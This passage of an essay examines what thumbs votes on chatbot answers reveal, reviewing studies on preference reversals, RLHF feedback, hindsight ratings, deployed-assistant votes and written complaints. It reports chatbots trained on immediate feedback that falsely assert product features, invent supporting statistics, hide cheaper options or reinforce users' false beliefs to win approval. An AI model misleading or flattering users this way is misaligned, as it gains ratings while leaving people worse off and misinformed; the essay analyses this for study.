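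In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to RLHF, arguing that people who label chatbot answers often construct a preference on the spot, so the label partly depends on how the developer asked for it. In two datasets, they found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These large effects show how much the labels depend on inconsistent raters, but not that people rank chatbot answers differently when rating them singly than when choosing between them. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect preferences to be fairly stable where one answer is clearly better, which would leave less room for reversals.

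Even if chatbot answers produce reversals, that would not show that the pairwise comparison is right and the thumbs vote wrong. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) points out that the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable. Seeing two answers together can reveal a serious omission, but it can also make people care about a difference they would never notice when using either answer. The comparison is still the more direct measure of decision utility, because the person chooses between the answers.

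A user with one answer on the screen can still choose whether to accept it or keep looking. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a house buyer who must accept or reject each house as it comes on the market. For a chatbot user, c would be what they expect to get by asking again or looking elsewhere, minus the trouble of doing so. A vote that followed this standard would record a choice in a fairly strict sense. But pressing thumbs up doesn't commit the user to the answer, and someone in a hurry may press thumbs down and use the answer anyway.

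### Voting to teach, complain or thank

A user can also press a button for a purpose other than showing which answer they would choose. Imagine a British user who gets an excellent summary with American spelling, which they had asked the chatbot to avoid. They would choose this summary over any other they could get, but they press thumbs down because they want the chatbot to stop using American spelling. Another user gets no help but presses thumbs up because the chatbot admitted that it didn't know. A third presses thumbs up to say thank you, which would fit the finding in *CharacterFlywheel* that thumbs up tend to come as a conversation ends.

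Teachers often use praise to guide pupils. A piano teacher says "good" to a beginner whose scale is uneven but better than last week's, but would not say it to an advanced pupil who played it the same way. A sensible pupil would not take this praise as a measure of how much the teacher enjoyed the scale. If a user votes in the same way, the vote depends on what they think the chatbot will learn from it, and a developer who reads it as a measure of the answer's value to the user will misunderstand it.

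Experimental evidence suggests that people act differently when they think they are training an AI system, although it comes from a bargaining game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Anyone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

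In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants accept or reject 24 proposed splits of $10. They told some participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. Those participants rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $1 to $3, than a control group who heard nothing about training. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group training an AI that only other people would meet. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people training an AI for themselves. However, rejecting an unfair offer meant giving up at most 15 cents, because participants received 5 per cent of the amount from one randomly chosen round.

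Across five experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool found in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) that people who had changed their behaviour to train an AI kept up the new behaviour when they played again, even though the researchers told them that their responses would no longer be used for training. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. A user who gets used to voting to teach the chatbot might likewise keep doing so without thinking about training each time.

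It is less certain that these people were trying to teach. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Washington University in St. Louis's account of the research, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

In three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool separated strategy from principle more sharply. They told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that the same participants or others would make later. To earn as much as possible, a participant should have accepted unfair offers, both to keep the money and to teach the AI to accept such offers from them in future. Participants rejected them instead, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a sign of intuition.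 This is good evidence against a selfish strategy but weaker evidence against deliberate teaching, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to insist on fairness would also have rejected the offers.

Most people may not change their behaviour when they know it will be used to train AI. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could decide whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read about how it would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. The readers had chosen to read, so they may already have cared more about fairness. But if chatbot users are similar, a small group who understand how their votes are used may vote to train the model, while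 everyone else votes for other reasons.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two of these papers as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgments to instil norms in a model. That claim goes somewhat beyond the experiments, in which people were responding to offers of money rather than annotating. The game makes it plausible that people vote differently on a chatbot's answer when they think about training, but this is still an open question.

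### Does a voluntary vote reveal more than a survey answer?

The best argument for treating the vote as a choice is that it is voluntary. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a long-standing problem in surveys, where people without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Paid raters have to score even a routine greeting, but a chatbot user with no opinion can skip the vote, as users do after most answers. Voting takes a little time and attention, so those who vote presumably have some reason to.

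A small change to the threshold rule shows what a developer might gain from this. Let k be the cost of pressing a button, and suppose that a user votes only when the answer is far enough from their standard to be worth the trouble:

thumbs up if v(answer) > c + k, thumbs down if v(answer) < c − k, and otherwise no vote.

If c is 5 and k is 2, a thumbs up means the user values the answer at more than 7, and a thumbs down means less than 3. If the same user had to vote on every answer, a thumbs up would mean only that the value was above 5. So each voluntary vote could be more informative, even though there are fewer of them.

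But this rule assumes that voting is more worthwhile the further an answer is from the user's standard. The British user valued the summary highly and voted because they hoped to correct the chatbot's spelling habit. Their effort shows that they cared about something, but not that they would have chosen a different answer.

A developer can also learn little about the direction of the vote from the effort it takes, because thumbs up and thumbs down each take one click. A thumbs vote lacks the sacrifice that makes a choice between answers good evidence of decision utility, as when the applicant takes the blunt list and gives up the flattering reply.

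Even a real sacrifice can be hard to interpret. Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money, if only a few cents, every time they rejected an offer that counted. The researchers had assigned them at random to groups that differed only in what they were told about the AI. But an economist who saw only their decisions might conclude that the training groups cared more about fair splits than the control group did.

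## Does the vote predict how useful the answer will prove?

Even if users vote based on how useful they expect an answer to be, they may be wrong. A vote can also predict usefulness when the user wasn't trying to predict anything, since correct answers may tend to be pleasant to read.

To forecast an answer's usefulness well, a user has to know what they want it for, be able to check it, and foresee what they will do with it. The job applicant with the blunt list of faults knows they want an interview. They can reread the letter to check some criticisms, such as that the first paragraph repeats the advertisement, but they can't check a claim that this employer stops reading after half a page. The list will help only if they revise the letter, so they also have to consider how tired they will be this evening.

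Any one of these can be missing. Someone who asks for "a good laptop" may discover after a month of commuting that they mostly cared about weight. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together knows what they want but probably can't check the reply. And someone may sincerely give a sound exercise plan a thumbs up but get no benefit from it because they never start.

### How an answer can inflate its own forecast

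Often the main evidence a user has about an answer is the answer itself. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal account of why this matters. They start from the user's utility after the conversation ends, which adds up how well things go for the user at each later step:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

The conversation ends at step k, and N is the number of later steps counted. At step t, sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is what the user does. The function r gives how good that state and action are for a user with preferences θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. U is close to realised usefulness.

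Now let z be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let EU(s, z) be the utility that a user in that state of mind can expect if the world is in state s. Liang and colleagues define two values:

foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w).

Here b is the user's belief about the world. P is the belief of a world model, a separate model that predicts outcomes, and w is that model's internal state. So the hindsight value is still an expectation, and it is only as accurate as the world model.

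The chatbot's output affects z, which appears in both formulas. It belongs in EU(s, z) because advice changes what the user does and therefore how things turn out. But in the foresight value, z also determines b, the user's belief about which world they are in. A false statement can raise the foresight value by changing this belief, without making the user better off. It can't raise the hindsight value this way, as long as w doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

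In one of the paper's examples, a simulated shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option C has 8K and costs $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the chatbot's product information does not specify its resolution. The chatbot says that B has 8K, and the shopper chooses B. Suppose that B is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it does not, and that three in ten such televisions have it. If the chatbot has made the shopper 95 per cent sure, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The shopper expects B to have 8K, but it probably does not. These probabilities are invented to show how the two values can differ. A more emphatic assurance would raise the foresight value without changing the hindsight value.

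Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater misses by not waiting long enough. If r always lies between r_min and r_max, then ignoring everything after N steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 per day, the factor γᴺ⁺¹ is 0.9 for an immediate rating, 0.43 after a week and 0.04 after 30 days. So a month's wait would be enough for most purposes. For advice about a pension, γ should be much closer to 1, and no practical wait would make the bound small.

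### Two shopping assistants with the same ratings

Liang and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on feedback given in hindsight. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

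Participants saw a list of products without their features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. At each step they could ask about the required feature, ask about the price, or decide. The chatbot's replies were pre-generated. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

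The researchers also scored each decision for "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the participant paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
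|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a developer comparing them by these ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the second, although it led people to much better purchases. Once participants knew the outcome, the first chatbot's mean rating fell by 1.09 points, while the second's hardly changed.

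The two chatbots' immediate ratings also differed in how well they predicted individual outcomes. They correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). If each test covered the 100 people who used that chatbot, these p-values correspond to correlations with magnitudes of about 0.34 and 0.07. Even the larger correlation is modest, and if both are positive, the difference between them is barely statistically significant.

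Still, the pattern makes sense, because shoppers can only go by what the chatbot tells them. An honest chatbot tells some of them that a product is suitable and others that it isn't, so their ratings can reflect the facts. If the chatbot tells nearly everyone that the product is suitable, the ratings can't separate the people it suits from the rest. How well a rating predicts usefulness therefore depends on how honest the answer is, and a developer who finds that immediate ratings predict it well for one chatbot can't assume they will for the next.

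The fall in ratings is some evidence that participants had first rated the chatbot by how useful they expected it to be, because a person who was rating only its manners had no reason to change their mind. But the second question asked about long-term satisfaction, which may have prompted people to consider the outcome. Those who had just learned that they had bought the wrong television were probably also in a worse mood.

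There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to thumbs votes. Participants used a five-point satisfaction scale, and nobody knows which ratings would have become thumbs down. They shopped for products in imaginary stores and could not ask the chatbot their own questions. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so the average fall probably understates how much buyers' ratings fell. The median participant also finished in just under five minutes, which left very little time to gain hindsight.

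The training feedback did not come from people either, but from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two stores and chose the more satisfactory service. In a separate check, the model's choice matched that of the majority of 30 human participants in all ten scenarios, an encouraging result from a small sample.

The training results with simulated customers were more extreme than the human ones. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an older model, and measured satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, satisfaction was 0.97 and true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. Training on immediate feedback about shopping also affected an unrelated task, as Llama-3-8B's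 accuracy at recognising made-up answers to questions fell from 0.57 to 0.50. After hindsight training it was 0.58.

Hindsight ratings can also miss flaws in an answer. In one simulated case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable model, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. A customer who sees only the machine they bought will find that the racks adjust and have no reason to complain. By the researchers' measure, the purchase scores about 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hindsight may still reward a chatbot for concealing information, which matters for their proposal to collect training labels by simulating outcomes.

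### Answers that users cannot check

The shoppers had no access to the facts. Even with access, people can misjudge an answer if checking it is hard or time is short.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people whether the outputs of small models were correct. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

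After RLHF, evaluators approved of the outputs more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for programming. The outputs were hardly more correct. On questions that both versions of a model got wrong, evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
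|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it, but this conclusion now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have determined the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so under these conditions training could teach a model only to sound right.

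Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They restored the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the original pattern disappeared. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt how far standard training leads models to do so.

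The figures from before RLHF may be more useful for understanding thumbs votes, because they do not depend on how RLHF changed the models. Evaluators accepted between 30 and 47 per cent of those wrong outputs, although they were paid for accuracy and probably spent longer on each answer than most chatbot users would. A user in a hurry is unlikely to do better on tasks like these. But the models were weak by current standards and the tasks were deliberately hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how often users miss errors in everyday answers.

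People who can't check a conclusion can still look at the reasons for it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, Landes and colleagues found that people adopted an AI system's moral advice at low rates when it was badly justified. That is sensible, but it protects users only against bad advice that comes with bad reasons. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one trained model invented statistics to support its choice, and an evaluator agreed with it because of them.

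### Advice that takes weeks to work

A user judging personal advice also has to predict their own behaviour. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Straight afterwards, they rated the conversation and said whether they intended to follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent returned to report what they had done and how they felt.

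People predicted their own behaviour fairly well. Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, and those who had stated a stronger intention to follow it were more likely to have done so. Participants had also rated the advice for concreteness, safety, surprise, and value to themselves and others. When the researchers analysed these ratings together with intention, only surprise made a detectable further difference. The perceived value of the advice may still have mattered, since people presumably intend to follow advice because they think it valuable.

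It is much less clear that the advice helped. People who followed it rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than people who didn't. But the gap was the same in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. On a combined measure of well-being, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the control group straight after the conversation, and two to three weeks later the groups did not detectably differ.

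A thumbs vote based on mood would therefore have slightly favoured the chat about hobbies, and a vote based on the intention to act would have predicted action. Neither would have shown whether the advice improved anyone's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Well-being is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because good career advice might lead to a better job and a stressful month. Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

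Flattery may affect this part of the forecast too. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them more. The researchers did not vary the flattery, so people who were already keen to act may have drawn more of it from the chatbot. If flattery does make people act, it could make the forecast "I will use this" more accurate without improving the advice.

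*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. It collected immediate ratings of people's conversations with language models and later asked for follow-up ratings. It obtained both for 71 of 182 conversations. In interviews, participants said they had revised ratings after running the code, trying out an idea or seeing some other direct result. Others reconsidered when a Slack message or something they were reading happened to remind them of the advice. A disappointing result did not necessarily lead them to reject the whole response. Because fewer than half of the conversations received both ratings, the sample may over-represent those that people had a reason to think about again. But the interviews suggest that people learn the outcome at different times, some within minutes and others only if something happens to remind them.

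### Felt learning and measured learning

In teaching, researchers can measure the outcome directly. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material to 149 physics students at Harvard. For one topic, half the students heard a polished lecture, while the other half tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. For the next topic, the groups swapped. Both groups had the same handouts and saw the same solutions.

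At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. In the active classes, they reported learning less, by 0.56 standard deviations, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test.

Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed by comparison. Students who considered the instructor effective also felt they had learned more, and the interviewees mostly took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. When the researchers accounted for how effective students considered the instructor, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned.

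A chatbot can give a student a complete, fluent solution, or a hint and a request to try the next step. The solution is more useful to a student who only wants to hand in the homework. If they want to pass the exam, the hint may be more useful, but they might still give it a thumbs down because it left them feeling confused. This example extrapolates from 90-minute classes to single answers.

Students in this study were judging learning that had already taken place, and they took the test minutes later, so they did not have to predict anything. They misjudged their learning because they could not observe how much they had learned. Waiting for the outcome would therefore improve a vote only if the user can see the outcome, such as a test result.

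The reversal does not always occur. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a similar randomised trial in which medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. It suggests that students at this stage of their education may be better at judging their own learning, although the different subject matter could also explain the result. Deslauriers and colleagues found that felt and measured learning matched better among students who already knew more physics, which gives some support to the first explanation. By contrast, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77 per cent in classes with little. This is an association in survey data, so other differences between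 the classes may explain it.

Smooth delivery also seems to affect how people judge chatbot answers. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually. Unless watching the text arrive helped people understand it, the answers were equally useful either way, and users who were only predicting usefulness, and doing so accurately, would have judged them the same.

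### When an immediate vote is a good guide

Immediate votes can still be useful forecasts, because many requests easily meet all three conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email knows what they meant to say, can read the new version in seconds and is about to send it. They may be wrong about how the recipient will react, but they can judge well whether the email is shorter and still says what they meant.

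The vote often predicts usefulness even better when the answer is code the user can run at once. Suppose a user asks for a script to rename 200 holiday photographs by date, runs it, checks the folder and then votes. The user has already seen the result, so the vote is nearly a hindsight rating, even if it comes two minutes after they read the answer. The time since reading matters only as a rough guide to whether the user has seen the result. A user who returns to press thumbs down after discovering a mistake is also rating in hindsight, using the same button.

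But running code tests only the cases someone tries. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark that supplied the problems had about 34 tests per problem. In the main study, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. This hardly matters for the holiday photographs, because the code only has to work on the folder in front of the user. If the user asks for a payroll function that must handle leap years, unpaid leave and employees who start mid-month, a successful first run is much weaker evidence, and a thumbs up given after it is still largely a forecast.

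## What do votes in deployed assistants show?

Most experiments on chatbot ratings use recruited participants and scales with five or seven points. Companies that run chatbots have far more real thumbs votes but publish little about them. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by two researchers at Anthropic and two outside colleagues, is an exception. It covers 563,612 interactions that Claude users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users rated 79.8 per cent of them positively.

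The paper examines whether users like conversations that could undermine their judgement. A chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might distort their value judgements by calling their partner toxic and telling them to leave. It might also distort their actions by writing a message to an ex-partner that the user sends unchanged, although it isn't what they would have wanted to say. A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion.

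Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 read the rest up to the message that the user had rated, and graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, which the paper calls "actualised" distortion.

The paper charts each group's positivity rate without giving the figures, but describes how the rates compare with the 79.8 per cent baseline.

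| Group of conversations | What the user must have written | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | No particular statement | Above baseline for all three |
| Actualised distortion of beliefs | That they were now convinced, had acted on the false belief, or regretted believing it | Above baseline |
| Actualised distortion of value judgements | Regret or discomfort about a value they took from the chatbot | Well below baseline |
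| Actualised distortion of actions | Regret or resentment about something they did because of the chatbot | Well below baseline |

The natural interpretation is that users' votes reflect harm only once they have noticed it. A user who loses a friend after sending a message the chatbot wrote knows that something went wrong, but one whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory thinks they have learned something important. Anthropic's interpretation is roughly the same: it writes that users rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably "at least in the moment".

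### How the labels shape the result

Much of this pattern follows from the researchers' definitions. They counted a conversation as an actualised distortion of values or actions only if the user expressed regret or something like it. The paper's examples include "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Users who had just written this unsurprisingly pressed thumbs down. Users who sent the same kind of message and suffered for it, but never complained to Claude, were not counted. The low rate therefore doesn't show how harmed users vote in general.

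The rule for beliefs was looser, since users could qualify either by expressing regret or by saying that Claude had opened their eyes. So ratings were high for the label that allowed gratitude and low for the labels that required regret. If the researchers had required regret for false beliefs too, that group's positivity rate would probably also have been below the baseline.

Even the grades for potential depended partly on how users reacted. For value judgements, the classifier had to consider whether the user pushed back, and the screening step listed pushback as a sign of healthy use. Users who argue with an answer are presumably more likely to press thumbs down. If the classifier kept many of them out of the flagged group but they still counted towards the baseline, the flagged group would have a higher positivity rate even if distortion had no effect on votes.

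These objections don't undermine the narrower finding that more than three-quarters of the votes on conversations with an actualised distortion of beliefs were thumbs up. A developer who looked for such conversations only among the thumbs down would have missed most of them. This still depends on the classifier having correctly judged, from the transcript alone, that the beliefs were false.

The researchers found that over 95 per cent of the classifier's grades were within one level of the human raters' grades. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. It counts a mild case graded as moderate as agreement, even though the line between mild and moderate decides whether a conversation is flagged. Random errors of this kind would usually shrink a real difference between groups rather than create a false one, so errors that depend on how pleased the user sounds are more worrying.

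The group with distorted value judgements may also be very small. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, not selected for votes, the researchers found no actualised cases of this kind. The regretful users had also already written their complaint when Claude produced the message they voted on, so some may have been rating its apology.

### Other reasons for the higher ratings

Conversations about relationships or health may get more thumbs up than conversations about code for reasons unrelated to distortion. A program that fails to run annoys its user immediately, while advice about a marriage seldom fails right away. The researchers considered this explanation and found the same pattern in every topic area, which counts against it. But topic areas are broad, and "personal relationships" presumably includes both people who want a birthday message for a colleague and people whose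 husbands have just left them. The second group may be much more grateful for any reply.

Timing also complicates the comparison. The positivity rate rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025. Conversations flagged as having potential for distortion also became more common, especially after May 2025, so a larger share of them come from months when users gave more favourable ratings overall. The average positivity rate was about 77.3 per cent up to April 2025 and 82.7 per cent from May. If three-quarters of the flagged conversations came from the later period and users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same month, their positivity rate would be about 81.3 per cent, or 1.5 points above the baseline. Timing could therefore explain a small gap but not a large one.

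The users may also differ, since those who treat Claude as a close friend or an authority are more likely to have conversations with potential for distortion, and they may vote favorably whatever it tells them. To separate the user's effect on the vote from the answer's, a researcher would need to know how the same user would have voted on a different reply. The paper acknowledges that it lacks this comparison.

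The researchers also compared each topic's monthly share of all rated interactions with the monthly rate of potential distortion within that topic, regardless of whether the ratings were thumbs up or thumbs down. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This fits the idea that users are drawn to distorting conversations, but the evidence is weak because the data cover only about 14 months, and any two quantities that rise steadily over that period will correlate strongly. Software's share of the votes was falling, which would just as easily produce a negative correlation.

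### Who votes?

A positivity rate describes only the people who voted, and very few do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the study of Google's coding assistant, the roughly 200 votes came from about 120 of some 6,300 conversations, or 2 per cent. Voting was more common on BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, whose users voted on 5 to 6 per cent of its messages, according to *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). People trying out a new chatbot may be more willing to vote than programmers in the middle of their work.

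A low voting rate would do little harm if voters were a random sample of users, but the positivity rate is skewed when pleased and displeased users vote at different rates. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer and 60 per cent are pleased with it. If 4 per cent of the pleased users vote thumbs up and 2 per cent of the others vote thumbs down, the answer gets 240 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. The positivity rate is then 75 per cent, although only 60 per cent of users were pleased.

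It is easier to see the general rule with odds, which are the share of one outcome divided by the share of the other:

odds of a thumbs up = odds that a user is pleased × (voting rate of pleased users / voting rate of other users).

In the example, the odds that a user is pleased are 60/40, or 1.5. Pleased users vote twice as often as displeased ones, so the odds that a vote is a thumbs up are 3, or 75 per cent. Ten times as many votes would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 60 per cent, because the formula does not depend on the number of voters.

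Claude's baseline positivity rate of 79.8 per cent is weak evidence of how many users were pleased overall. By the formula, the share would be about 66 per cent if pleased users voted twice as often as the others, and about 89 per cent if they voted half as often. The rise from 72.8 to 83.7 per cent nearly doubles the odds of a thumbs up, but this may be because users became much happier with Claude, because displeased users became less inclined to vote, or both.

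Selection could also produce the gap between flagged conversations and the baseline. Suppose two-thirds of users are pleased in both groups. If pleased users vote twice as often as the others in ordinary conversations, the positivity rate there is 80 per cent. If they vote three times as often in conversations about personal troubles, because they are more eager to say thank you, the rate there is 86 per cent, even though the same share of users is pleased.

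These voting rates are invented, but real figures suggest that Claude's voters are unusual. In November 2025, about 5 per cent of rated interactions had mild potential to distort beliefs, compared with about 1.7 per cent of general traffic in a week that December. Moderate signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress, appeared in about 4 per cent of rated interactions and 1.8 per cent of general traffic. *Who's in Charge?* warns against comparing the two sets of absolute rates directly, because voters are a self-selected group. Still, the difference suggests that people vote more often in emotional conversations than in routine ones. Anthropic adds that the votes probably over-represent both notably helpful and notably bad conversations.

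Despite this problem, an A/B test can still show which model pleases more users. If the ratio of the two voting rates is the same for both models, that model will also have the higher positivity rate. But a new model may change the ratio. For example, a warmer model might prompt more thumbs-up votes, given as thanks, from users who would have been equally pleased with the old model but would not have voted.

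### What users write next

Users also react to an answer by writing another message. "Make it shorter" suggests that the answer was too long, and the user had to write it anyway to get a better one. Developers can compare votes with these follow-up messages, which require no extra effort from the user.

*Reading Between the Lines* used a language model to label the emotional tone of developers' messages after the first in each conversation. The model labelled about 7 per cent of all turns negative and 1 per cent positive, so this method found a reaction more than 13 times as often as the buttons did. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, its labels matched theirs 75 per cent of the time.

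The tone of a user's next message often agreed with their vote, but the two were far from interchangeable. Only 32 turns had both a vote and a message with a clear tone. The reported test statistic (χ² = 7.98) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is substantial but very uncertain in so small a sample. Most of the roughly 200 votes were on answers that the user followed with a neutral message or none at all. The last answer in a conversation never gets a next message, and according to *CharacterFlywheel*, that is typically when users give a thumbs up. A developer who reads only the messages may therefore miss many successes that are recorded as votes.

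Four-fifths of the votes on Claude's answers were positive, whereas seven-eighths of the Google developers' messages with a clear tone were negative. The products and users differ, but we would expect written messages to be more negative anyway. Users who want a better answer have to say what is wrong, because pressing thumbs down will not get them one, while satisfied users have no need to write anything.

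Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a person had liked or disliked a chatbot's message. Its balanced accuracy was about 75 per cent when it was given only the conversation up to and including that message, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This rose to about 95 per cent when it was also given the person's next message.

Much of this gain comes from how the dataset was made. Crowdworkers rated every message and, whenever they disliked one, then explained what was wrong with it, so the model could do well just by recognising a complaint. Shi and colleagues also tested the model, without further training, on 923 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, where users were free to complain or not. In that test, the next message raised a related score, balanced F1, only from 64.8 to 71.2. This smaller gain is probably closer to what a developer could expect in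 practice, although newer models should be better at reading complaints.

### Is written feedback useful for training?

If users' next messages contain so many reactions, developers might learn more from them than from votes. Researchers disagree about this.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. They counted any sign that the previous answer had fallen short as feedback, including a rephrased request or a question about something missing. The second user message contained feedback in 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday use, and in 43 of 74 from LMSYS, where people mostly came to test models. Positive feedback was rare in both. These rates are much higher than Google's 8 per cent because they include messages with a neutral tone, such as a polite request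 to label an axis.

Liu and colleagues then used the complaints to produce better answers for training a model. This improved the model's performance on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests. They also had a stronger model answer the LMSYS requests that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch. A reward model that was not given the complaint scored the answer that used it higher only 19 per cent of the time. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, the figure was 48 per cent. In these tests, users' complaints seemed to be a poor guide to better answers.

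In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the judging is at fault. They had a model revise the criticised answer in 1,000 cases from real conversations, sometimes with the user's criticism and sometimes without. Another model decided whether each revision had dealt with the problem. The criticism raised a large model's success rate from 70 to 89 per cent and a small model's from 26 to 53 per cent.

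They also looked at the cases where only the revision made with the criticism had solved the problem. A judge model compared the two revisions without seeing the criticism, and could pick one or call a tie. It picked the successful revision 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. If automatic judges often miss the improvements that users ask for, Liu and colleagues' comparisons would have understated the value of the feedback.

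This is a serious objection, but the study counted a revision as successful if it addressed the criticism, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the criticism. Users can also be wrong, so an answer that does what they asked is not always better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by planting known errors in good answers. Feedback helped there too, raising success from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for the large model and from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent for the small one. Human checks agreed well with the automatic measure on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but much less well on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24).

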